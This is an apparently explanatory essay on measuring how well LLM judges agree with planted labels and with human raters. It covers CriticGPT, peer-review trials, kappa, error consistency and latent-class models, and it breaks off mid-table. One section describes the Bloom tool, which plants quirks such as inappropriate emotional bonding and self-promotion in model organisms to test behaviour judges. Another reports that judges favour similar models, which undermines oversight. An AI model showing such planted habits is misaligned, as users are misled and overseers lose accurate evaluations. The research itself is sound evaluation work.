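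To test difficulty further, the researchers gave the altered paper to a fresh copy of the model, told it that someone had broken one of the paper's claims, and asked it to find the error. Gemini found 47% of its own remaining errors and GPT 5 found 53% of its own, and the researchers discarded all of these. They then sampled one error per paper from each model's set, 713 in total, and tested five models from 2025 on them. GPT 5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses and 9% with its first guess.

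These scores depend on the filter as well as on the models. Before the researchers sampled errors, the last difficulty test removed about half of the pool, all of them errors that a model had already found. A stricter filter would have lowered the scores further. The 39.1% score is therefore useful for comparing models, but it isn't an estimate of how many errors GPT 5 would find in real papers, where nobody has removed the easy ones.

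Filtering for difficulty could also have favored planted errors that models miss because they aren't really errors. Three machine learning researchers checked a sample for this and judged 53 of the 59 errors planted by Gemini (90%) and 57 of the 59 planted by GPT 5 (97%) to be valid. The invalid ones mostly restated an assumption or limitation that was already in the paper. So most of the difficulty is genuine, though models were right not to flag the invalid errors.

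Using one model both to plant errors and to judge them could also bias the results, since the model might recognize its own style or think of the same mistakes again. Xi and colleagues left such pairings out when they ranked the models. Their raw results show no sign of an advantage, because GPT 5 came first on both sets of errors and Gemini came last on both. But each model had already discarded the errors it could find, which would hide any advantage. Bologna and colleagues, who didn't filter errors this way, saw no particular bias toward GPT-4.1 in detecting the errors it had planted. But their judges could compare the altered report with the original, so recognizing the planter's style would have helped little. Neither study rules out a bias on an ambiguous criterion such as condescension, where a model might use the same notion of condescension to plant violations and to judge them.

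### Planted bugs that people miss

CriticGPT's developers found that planted bugs were harder for people to catch than natural ones, although the evidence so far might suggest the opposite. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also gave the contractors an LLM critic and told them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for LLM critics and for the researchers themselves.

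Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. ChatGPT's result is important because ChatGPT, unlike CriticGPT, had not trained on bugs that contractors inserted in the same way. The rule about the critic should also have put the models at a disadvantage, since it favored bugs that a model sometimes missed.

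The contractors made fewer comments than the models. McAleese and colleagues considered this the main reason the contractors caught fewer bugs, ahead of gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the planted bug, but it is also more likely to include trivial or imaginary problems, and the models' critiques contained many more of these than the contractors' did. A test that counts only planted bugs favors longer lists because it doesn't penalize trivial or imaginary complaints.

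McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with "human-detected" bugs, which arose naturally in ChatGPT's code and came from answers where a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear issue. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. But the comparison is uneven, because the natural set includes only bugs that a person had already caught. Some of the natural bugs that everybody overlooked may be harder to catch than anything the contractors inserted. The same problem arises whenever researchers collect natural violations by asking people to find them.

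Inserted and natural bugs also differed in kind, which affected the model trained on them. Compared with ChatGPT, one version of CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on human-detected ones. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Testing that version only on inserted bugs would therefore have overstated its ability to find natural ones. Much of CriticGPT's skill still carried over to natural bugs, since contractors preferred the final version's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on human-detected bugs. The researchers suggest that models could insert the bugs instead of people, which might make them more like models' natural mistakes.

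They also looked for signs of editing by training models to classify code as altered or unaltered. Small models did poorly, so the edits probably left no easily detected traces. Larger models did better, perhaps because they detected the bugs themselves or perhaps because they detected subtler traces of editing. Distinguishing these explanations would require controls such as harmless edits.

Contractors comparing critiques of code with an inserted bug saw a description of the bug, which made their ratings more consistent. They agreed more about whether a critique included that bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better than they did when comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated code, where no bug was described.

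For code, the description helps because it turns an open-ended question into one that raters can check. The same method would be risky for condescension. If the shop's team told its raters "somebody inserted this remark to be condescending", they would probably agree more often that it was. Because some of that agreement would come from the hint, the labels would be more reliable but no more valid.

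### False findings and omissions

Bologna and colleagues' radiology judges detected most of the planted false findings but did worse with omissions, which they undercounted whenever there was more than one. The researchers compared the planted and reported counts using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when both sets of counts put the reports in the same order. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, tau was 0.87–0.91 for false findings and 0.74–0.75 for omissions.

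The team knows how many findings GPT-4.1 removed, so a careless expert can't explain the undercounting, although a few of the planted labels may be wrong. The omissions should also have been easy to find. GPT-4.1 was told to leave the rest of the report unchanged, so the judge was comparing two nearly identical texts. A report someone else wrote about the same scan would differ from the reference in almost every sentence, and a missing finding would be harder to notice.

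Studies that plant only additions could therefore make a judge look better than it is. The shop has the same problem if its criterion is honesty instead of condescension. Adding a false delivery date to a reply is easy, but the dishonesty customers complain about may be leaving out a fee.

The judges' counts matched the experts' less well on natural errors. Bologna and colleagues used a second dataset of 148 chest X-rays, with three candidate reports for each, in which experts had counted the errors. Tau was 0.52–0.59 for false findings and omissions, and 0.26–0.47 for the four rarer types. The comparison with planted errors isn't exact, because the reports came from different datasets and the experts' counts contain mistakes. But the gap for false findings is large, and its direction is consistent with planted errors being easier for a judge that can compare the report with the original.

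Most of the judges also reported too many errors when the experts had counted fewer than six, and too few when the experts had counted more than six. Random error in the experts' counts would produce some of this pattern even if the judges had no such bias, an effect called regression to the mean. If an expert reports only one error in a chest X-ray report, that count is more likely to be too low than too high, so a second careful reader will on average find more, just as they will on average find fewer if the expert reports eleven. Two radiologists might show the same pattern when compared with each other, so it would help to know how much the experts' own counts differ.

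### How often experts miss planted errors

Medical journals planted errors in papers to test peer review long before LLM judges existed. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and randomly assigned 420 reviewers to five groups. The groups differed in whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report commented on an average of two weaknesses, and none of the arrangements made a significant difference to this number. One group received the paper in the usual way, without knowing about the study, so its members had no reason to treat the paper as a test.

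*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

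Some reviewers received training between the papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but the training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

These figures include only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and they may have noticed others. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in a trial may recommend rejection without listing the rest. But this can't fully explain the unreported errors, because reviewers in Schroter's trial who didn't reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did, even though they had good reason to mention problems that needed fixing. Reviewers most often detected biased randomization, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favors one group. More than 60% of those who rejected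 a paper identified it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

Reviewers can also miss problems with a paper's main message. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier study in which 68% of reviewers didn't notice that a fictitious paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

How far this applies to other panels is uncertain. The reviewers were assessing whole papers, and nobody had asked them to look for one kind of violation. Someone reading a four-line reply only for condescension should miss much less. The papers also contained many more serious errors than most accepted papers would, and a reviewer busy writing about one may overlook the next. Still, the reviewers were experts doing a familiar task, and the errors were mostly methodological, so differences in taste probably do not explain most of the misses. If such reviewers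 labeled a test set, a judge that found every planted error would often disagree with them.

### Planting a habit in a model

Some researchers plant a behavior in an AI model instead of a violation in a text. They call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) used model organisms to validate an Anthropic tool of the same name, a companion to Petri that measures how often a model shows a given behavior. A researcher describes the behavior, and the tool generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them on the model, and has a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10.

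The team made ten model organisms, each with a different quirk written into its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). One quirk was to form inappropriate emotional bonds with users. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with the quirky model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated this three times. The judge, which never saw the system prompts, gave clearly higher scores to the quirky model for nine of the ten quirks.

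The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one with the planted quirk, so the judge had no difference to detect. Anyone who had looked only at the planted labels would have blamed the judge for failing to tell the two models apart.

Telling two models apart is easier than labeling individual conversations correctly. The planted label applies to the model as a whole, which may not show its quirk in every conversation. Suppose a quirky model shows the behavior in 40 of 50 conversations and an ordinary model shows it in 2 or 3 of 50. A judge that misses half the real cases and wrongly flags a tenth of the others will flag about 21 conversations from the quirky model and 6 from the ordinary one. That difference is enough to tell the models apart, even though the judge missed about 20 real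 cases from the quirky model.

The comparison with human labels tests individual conversations directly. The researchers hand-labeled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Each behavior had only three or four transcripts, too few to tell how well the judge recognizes a particular one, such as sycophancy.

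Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' failures, which probably helped both models. The people who labeled the transcripts had also helped develop the tool, so the judge's instructions and the human labels may reflect an interpretation of each behavior that outsiders wouldn't share.

Opus 4.1 and the human labelers agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores. In the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one, the researchers found no systematic error. Some of these transcripts were highly technical, and in others the judge and the person interpreted borderline behavior differently. The test with planted quirks provides little evidence about such cases, because a model instructed to behave oddly usually does so in ways that are easy to recognize.

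## Why a judge can agree more with planted labels than with people

An LLM judge can match planted labels better than it matches people even when the judge and the people understand the criterion in exactly the same way, because the people may make more mistakes.

### Agreement when errors are independent

Suppose the shop's judge matches the planted label on a proportion $a$ of the replies, and each human rater matches it on a proportion $h$. Since the label is yes or no, there is only one way to depart from it. The judge and a rater therefore agree on a reply if both match the label or both depart from it. If their errors are independent, so that the judge does no worse on the replies that the rater gets wrong than on the others, their expected agreement is

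$$ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used this formula in *Beyond accuracy* to work out how often people and image classifiers would both be right or both be wrong by chance.

With $a = 0.95$ and $h = 0.75$, the judge and a rater agree on 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5% of replies. Two raters agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. The kappas in the table are for a test in which half the replies contain a planted remark and errors are equally common in both halves, so chance agreement is 50%.

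| Comparison | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with planted label | 95% | 0.90 |
| Rater with planted label | 75% | 0.50 |
| Judge with rater | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| Rater with rater | 62.5% | 0.25 |

The judge agrees very well with the planted labels but only moderately with the human raters. The labels and both sets of ratings could still reflect the same definition of condescension, with the raters making more mistakes than the judge in applying it.

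We should expect any decent judge to agree more with the planted labels than with the raters. The difference is $(1-h)(2a-1)$, which is positive whenever the judge does better than chance and the raters make any errors. A team therefore learns little from finding such a gap, though its size may still be informative.

The formula also implies that a rater will agree more with the judge than with another rater if the judge matches the label more often than the raters do and the raters beat chance. The difference is $(a-h)(2h-1)$, or 10 percentage points here. Something similar happened in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), where six people labeled web documents by features such as document type and education level. Each had a higher average kappa with two strong LLMs than with the other people. The study had no planted labels, so we can't tell who was right. The models may have been more accurate,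 or they may have given the most typical answers while each person had quirks.

Even if their errors aren't independent, the judge can't agree with these raters nearly as often as it agrees with the label. The judge differs from the label on 5% of replies and each rater does on 25%, so the judge and a rater must disagree on 20% to 30% of replies and agree on 70% to 80%.

### When people depart from the label together

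Errors often aren't independent. Let $A$ be 1 when the judge matches the label and 0 when it doesn't, and let $H$ be the same for a rater. Then

$$P(\text{agree}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, H).$$

The covariance is how much more often the two match the label together than independence predicts. It counts twice because, with their overall accuracies fixed, each extra reply on which both match the label requires another on which both depart from it. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021), which covers combining unreliable sources of labels, also separates out the agreement that independence doesn't predict.

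Suppose two raters in the example agree on 85% of replies instead of 62.5%, while each still matches the label on 75% and the judge still agrees with each of them on 72.5%. The excess agreement is 22.5 percentage points, so the covariance between raters is 0.1125. Both raters depart from the label on 17.5% of replies, compared with about 6% if their errors were independent.

These figures could arise, to within a percentage point, if each rater disagreed with the label 92% of the time on 20 of every 100 replies and 8% of the time on the other 80. Perhaps the 20 replies contain remarks like "As I explained last time", which the planter meant as put-downs and most raters consider harmless. Or the remarks might be plainly insulting but come near the end of long replies, where raters have started to skim. The agreement rates are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether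 the raters share a standard or miss the same insults. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) makes the related point that, without the true labels, the same responses from a group of judges can be compatible with both independent and correlated errors.

If the remarks near the end were also hard for the judge, it would tend to make its few errors on the same replies as the raters, and its agreement with them would rise from 72.5% toward 80%. Judges and people do sometimes find the same items hard. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which used LLM judges to mark answers to riddles, people disagreed with each other more often about the answers that divided the judges. In the example, though, whatever makes the raters disagree with the label doesn't affect the judge.

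Agreement among raters can also be high because all their errors fall on altered replies. Suppose half the replies are altered, and each rater misses half the planted remarks at random but never flags a clean reply. Each rater then matches the label on 75% of replies. Two raters agree on half of the altered replies and all of the unaltered ones, which is also 75% overall. That is well above the 62.5% expected if their errors were independent across all replies, so the covariance is positive even though no remark is harder to notice than another. A team should therefore apply the formula to altered and unaltered replies separately before interpreting any excess agreement.

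The same reasoning applies to the invented kappas from the first section, which were 0.80 between the judge and the planted label, 0.45 between the judge and a human, and 0.50 between two humans. In a balanced test with symmetric, independent errors, the kappa between any two raters, including the judge, is the product of their kappas with the label. Each human's kappa with the label would then be 0.45/0.80 ≈ 0.56, and the humans' kappa with each other would be about 0.56² ≈ 0.32. The invented figure is higher, at 0.50, so the humans probably share some of their disagreements with the label or make most of their errors on one kind of reply.

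### Six explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Would it show that the judge is better? |
|---|---|---|
| People overlook planted remarks | Raters pass altered replies, but change their minds once someone points out the remark | Yes, at noticing violations |
| People apply a different standard | Raters pass the same kinds of remark and don't change their minds | No, unless the planter's standard is the right one |
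| The planted remarks are easy for the judge | The judge's accuracy falls on natural violations, and the raters' accuracy falls less | No |
| The planter and the judge share a reading of the criterion | The judge matches this planter's labels better than another planter's | No |
| "Clean" replies contain natural violations | The judge flags unaltered replies, and careful reviewers agree with it | Yes, it is better than its score |
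| Violations are rare in one of the test sets | Kappas differ between the sets although error rates don't | No |

These explanations can be true together. A panel might miss a third of the planted remarks, notice another third without minding them, and flag the rest.

**People overlook violations.** The peer reviewers, for example, reported on average at most a third of the planted major errors. It also happens with ordinary labels. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which models had disagreed with the human annotators. Many of the apparent model errors were actually the annotators' mistakes, although most were still the models'. The researchers caution that they didn't check the records on which models and annotators agreed. They would have missed any mistakes that both made there.

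**People apply a different standard.** If a judge is stricter than the raters, most disagreements should be cases where it rejects something they accept. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to legal questions rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that they rejected in 0.9%. It sometimes rejected answers that were factually consistent with the official answer but left out detail, which suggests a stricter standard. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a human annotator labeled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator considered supported by their sources. The researchers think the model applied a strict rule against overstatement to borderline claims.

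Overlooked violations can also produce this one-sided pattern, because a rater who misses a problem passes the item, just like a rater who notices it and doesn't mind. Oversight is a less likely explanation in the legal study, where the raters had the official answer and the relevant documents in front of them. In the search study, the count of 12 is consistent with an annotator who was either more lenient than GPT-5.2 or less careful. The strongest evidence that whole panels can have different standards is still the split Narayanan found between two panels that were each reliable.

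**The planted remarks are easy for the judge.** This explanation requires a cue that the judge uses and people don't, such as a shift in style, because if the remarks were easy for everyone, the raters would match the label too. Natural violations would lack that cue. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so they may not carry over from one AI agent to another. For the same reason, they may not carry over from planted violations to natural ones.

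**The planter and the judge share a reading.** Even without a giveaway cue, a judge can agree with planted labels because it draws the line where the planter does, which may not be where customers draw it. This is a particular risk when a model does the planting, because models tend to make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They measured each model's actual accuracy with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice, at 51% against 41%.

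Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families. For every judge, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35–0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A judge might similarly agree with a planter's labels for condescension because both define it the same way. Choosing a judge from another developer may not solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Their questions had correct answers, though, so we don't know how large the effect is on an ambiguous criterion.

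**"Clean" replies contain natural violations.** This usually narrows the gap, because a judge that flags these violations is marked as raising false alarms. Raters who also flag them will agree with the judge and disagree with the label, which raises judge-human agreement above the prediction. In medicine, *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* similarly warns that ignoring errors in the reference test can make a new test look less accurate than it is.

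**Violations are rare in one of the test sets.** If only 5% of replies contain a violation instead of half, and the judge stays 95% accurate and the raters 75% accurate on both kinds of reply, percent agreement doesn't change but kappa falls. It drops from 0.90 to 0.63 between judge and label, from 0.45 to 0.13 between judge and rater, and from 0.25 to 0.06 between raters. If the shop measured the judge against planted labels in a balanced test and against people on everyday replies, it would be comparing 0.90 with 0.13, and much of that gap would come from the mix of replies. For this reason, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the correlation between errors instead of kappa to measure how much judges' errors overlap.

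### Error consistency

Percent agreement mixes two things: how accurate the raters are, and whether they make errors on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues separated them with a measure called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each response is correct, instead of to the response itself:

$$\text{error consistency} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

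Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the proportion of items on which both raters are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the proportion expected from independent errors, $ah + (1-a)(1-h)$. For the raters who agree on 85% of replies, error consistency is (0.85 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.60. Between the judge and those raters, it is 0. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025), two equally accurate raters would have an error consistency of 0.60 if one copied the other's response 60% of the time and answered independently otherwise.

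In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had people and neural networks classify pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency was 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very likely recognize objects in different ways.

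The shop's figures of 0.60 and 0 have the same pattern and support the same kind of conclusion, that something leads the raters away from the label but doesn't affect the judge. They don't show whether the cause is a more relaxed idea of condescension or a habit of skimming long replies. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Similar errors aren't strictly necessary, though, because two people who share a standard and err only through random slips will have an error consistency near 0. A value of 0 between judge and raters is therefore informative only if the raters are consistent with one another.

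The measure is also hard to interpret when accuracies differ, as they do when a judge outperforms people on planted labels. A judge at 95% accuracy and a rater at 75% can agree on at most 80% of replies, so their error consistency can't exceed (0.80 − 0.725)/(1 − 0.725) ≈ 0.27. Even if all the judge's errors fell on replies that the rater also got wrong, the two would look far less alike than the raters do at 0.60. A judge that matches every label gets 0 with any rater who makes mistakes, and the measure is undefined if both are perfect. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, so that the value reflects shared responses and not the difference in accuracy.

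Sampling error is another problem. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, so it would be wider for a shop with 200 replies. When they reanalyzed published comparisons of people and vision models, the general difference between humans and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models weren't statistically significant.

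Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. The extended measure could help when a judge has to name the type of violation. For plain yes/no verdicts, it gives the same value as the original.

The biggest problem for an ambiguous criterion is that both versions count any departure from the label as an error. If the label records one planter's opinion, an error consistency of 0.60 may mean that the raters share a good standard of their own.

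### Latent-class models

Another approach doesn't need planted labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. Its model assumes that each item has a hidden true class, such as "condescending" or "not condescending", and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each response to items in each class. An algorithm estimates the class of each item from the ratings, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and then re-estimates each rater's accuracy from those classes. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

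*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate accuracy from agreement alone, and for three raters who are each equally accurate on both classes, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Doubling accuracy and agreement and subtracting 1 rescales them so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. If errors are independent, the rescaled agreement of any two raters is the product of their rescaled accuracies. The raters in the original example agree with each other on 62.5% of replies, which becomes 0.25, and with the judge on 72.5%, which becomes 0.45. Each rater's rescaled accuracy is therefore √0.25 = 0.5, and the judge's is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Converting back gives the correct accuracies, 75% for each rater and 95% for the judge, without using the planted labels.

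If the two raters instead agree with each other on 85% of replies and everything else stays the same, their rescaled agreement is 0.70. Their estimated accuracy is then about 92%, and the judge's falls to about 77%. The method now ranks the raters far above the judge, even though the judge still matches the planted label on 95% of replies and the raters match it on 75%.

The two numbers measure agreement with the raters' consensus, which the method in effect treats as the truth. The consensus is the opposite of the label on the 20 replies in 100 where raters usually depart from it, and the same as the label on the other 80. Each rater matches the consensus 92% of the time. The judge matches it on 95% of the 80 replies and 5% of the 20, or 77% overall. If the raters share a reasonable standard, 77% is a fair measure of how well the judge applies it. But if they all skimmed the ends of long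 replies, the method counts the mistakes they share as correct answers.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, explain why this happens. The classic model assumes that errors are independent once the true class is known, so it treats any strong association between two tests as evidence that both are accurate. With only three tests, researchers can't check this assumption from the data. Pepe and Janes give the example of three hearing tests taken by 666 subjects whose true condition was known. The tests' errors were correlated, and the model overestimated how accurate the tests were. It estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when the true figure was 42%. The model's estimates also suggested diagnosing anyone who failed at least two tests, but this rule wrongly diagnosed 42% of the unimpaired subjects and missed 30% of the impaired ones.

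With a fourth rater, the model's fit can be checked, but the usual checks are poor at finding which raters have correlated errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which had correlated errors. The checks identified that pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 50–65% of the time. If the shop had two raters with a shared blind spot and two judges without one, the checks might well point to the judges instead. More flexible models, such as those in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, allow errors to depend on one another. But someone still has to decide which dependencies to include, and Okkaoglu and colleagues note that a model generally can't include them all.

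Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on pairs of statements that 100 people had labeled. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine carried about as much information as two independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of this gap on any dataset. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports only about two effective votes from 32 judges, by a similar measure. If the shop put nine such judges and two raters into a latent-class model, the model's estimate of the truth would probably follow the judges' shared opinions, and the raters would look inaccurate.

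Items that are hard for people explain little of this overlap. Kohli sorted the pairs into groups by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the shortfall on the main dataset with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. The judges must have other reasons for making the same mistakes, whether a shared misunderstanding or a kind of difficulty that doesn't divide people.

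Known labels for some of the items would help, and *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, discusses such a partial gold standard as a remedy. Planted violations can supply these labels when the criterion is checkable, but when it is ambiguous, they only replace the raters' opinion with the planter's as the model's reference point.

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each reply belongs to one of two hidden classes, whereas condescension comes in degrees. *AGORA* (2026) points out that when quality is continuous, the model is misspecified, and even unlimited data only lead it to the class model that fits the ratings best. Raters will disagree more about borderline replies than about plain insults, but the model has no term for an item's difficulty. An alternative called GLAD includes one, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy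 Research* (2026). However, GLAD assumes that a rater's errors are symmetric, so it can't represent a judge that is stricter than the human raters.

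## What it means for a judge to match or exceed human agreement

Researchers often conclude that a judge is as good as a person if it agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another. Zeng and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-4's ratings of commit messages (programmers' notes describing changes to code) with the average of six people's ratings. The correlation was close to those between pairs of the six, which they took as evidence of comparable performance. But He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this comparison doesn't show how closely one person would agree with the pooled ratings of the others.

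### Pooled labels are easier to match

Suppose three people label each of the shop's replies. Each of them matches the planted label on 75% of replies, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84.$$

The majority is more accurate than any one of the three people because two can outvote one who makes a mistake. If errors are independent, a judge that is 95% accurate agrees with any one of these people on 72.5% of replies, but with their majority on about 81%.

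Pooling people's labels also makes bad judges look better than they are. A judge that is only 70% accurate is less accurate than any of the three people. Yet it agrees with their majority on about 64% of replies, while the people agree with one another on 62.5%. A team that compared these two figures would wrongly conclude that the judge was slightly better than a person.

A fairer comparison scores people the same way as the judge, by measuring how well each rater agrees with the pooled label of the other raters. This is the held-out human baseline. If the shop hires a fourth, equally accurate rater, each of the four agrees with the majority of the other three on 67.2% of replies. The 70% judge's agreement with the majority is below this baseline, and the 95% judge's is well above it.

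The team has to leave each rater out of the pool, because otherwise the rater's own vote helps to decide the majority:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | 62.5% |
| One rater with the majority of three other raters | 67.2% |
| One rater with a majority of three that includes that rater | 81.3% |
| A 70% accurate judge with the majority of three raters | 63.8% |
| A 95% accurate judge with the majority of three raters | 80.9% |

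If raters are scored against a majority label that includes their own votes, raters who are right 75% of the time can look slightly better than a judge that is right 95% of the time.

Pooling cancels only the errors that raters make independently. In the earlier example, where raters disagree with the planted label together, each rater disagrees with it on 92% of one group of 20 replies, and the majority of three such raters disagrees with it on 98%. If the raters all skimmed the same replies, pooling makes their mistake more consistent.

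### "Human-like" and "super-consistent" judges

Han and colleagues avoided the problem with pooling when they measured kappa. Three annotators scored each of 1,994 answers, and the researchers calculated a judge's kappa with each annotator separately and averaged the results. They then measured how many standard deviations this average was from the average kappa between annotators. Of the 27 judges that passed both of their tests, they called 23 "human-like" because they were within one standard deviation of the human average, and the other four "super-consistent" because they were more than one standard deviation above it.

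Han and colleagues say that super-consistency could mean either greater reliability or oversimplification. As with the models that labeled web documents, we can't tell from agreement figures alone whether a judge is more accurate or only gives the most typical answers.

The evidence that these four judges differ from people is also weak. Their kappas were 0.804–0.813, compared with 0.801 between people, and the standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. With a cut-off of half a standard deviation, six judges would have counted as super-consistent, and with a cut-off of one and a half, none would have.

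The task was also close to checkable, since annotators and judges both had a reference answer. The annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks to continue, and they had weekly evaluation sessions afterwards, which would have given them a common standard. The results are good evidence that many models can compare two answers about as consistently as trained people can. The shop can learn much less from them about judging condescension, which has no reference answer.

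### Contested items

An overall agreement score can hide large differences between clear and contested items. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend grouping items by how much people agree about them. In one test, five people had labeled whether one statement made another true, made it false or left it open. The researchers ran Claude 3 Sonnet repeatedly as the judge and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well its most common answer agreed with the people's majority.

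| Pairs of statements | Share of pairs | Human with human | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to match the people over all pairs because it does better than they do on the contested pairs, which offsets its worse results on the clear ones. Yet the contested pairs are also where the judge agrees least with the majority.

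Most of the apparent lead on contested items could come from how the researchers select them. Suppose the shop picks out every reply on which two raters disagree. The raters' agreement with each other on those replies is then 0%. Anyone else who answers yes or no must agree with exactly one of the two raters each time, for an average of 50%, so even a coin flip would appear to beat the raters. In a similar simulation by Elangovan and colleagues, randomly assigned labels did appear to beat human agreement when enough of the items were contested.

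Selection also distorts the comparison on clear items, but there it favors people. Their alpha is 1.00 only because the researchers put unanimous pairs in that group. A sixth person would probably disagree with the other five now and then, and so would also show some gap on these pairs, although Elangovan and colleagues argue that a judge that really approximated the human majority would show none.

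### Comparing a judge with a held-out person

He and colleagues accounted for both problems when they reanalyzed three studies of LLM judges in software engineering. The first dataset has 1,163 short summaries of Java and Python code, each rated by three people for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The second has 400 commit messages, which six volunteers rated on how well they conveyed what had changed and why. In the third, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

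For each dataset, the researchers used the judge the original study recommended: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They compared the judge's scores with the median human rating. For the held-out human baseline, they compared each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. They also ran three 2026 models with the original prompts. All figures are alphas.

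| Criterion | Raters with one another | Held-out human baseline | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
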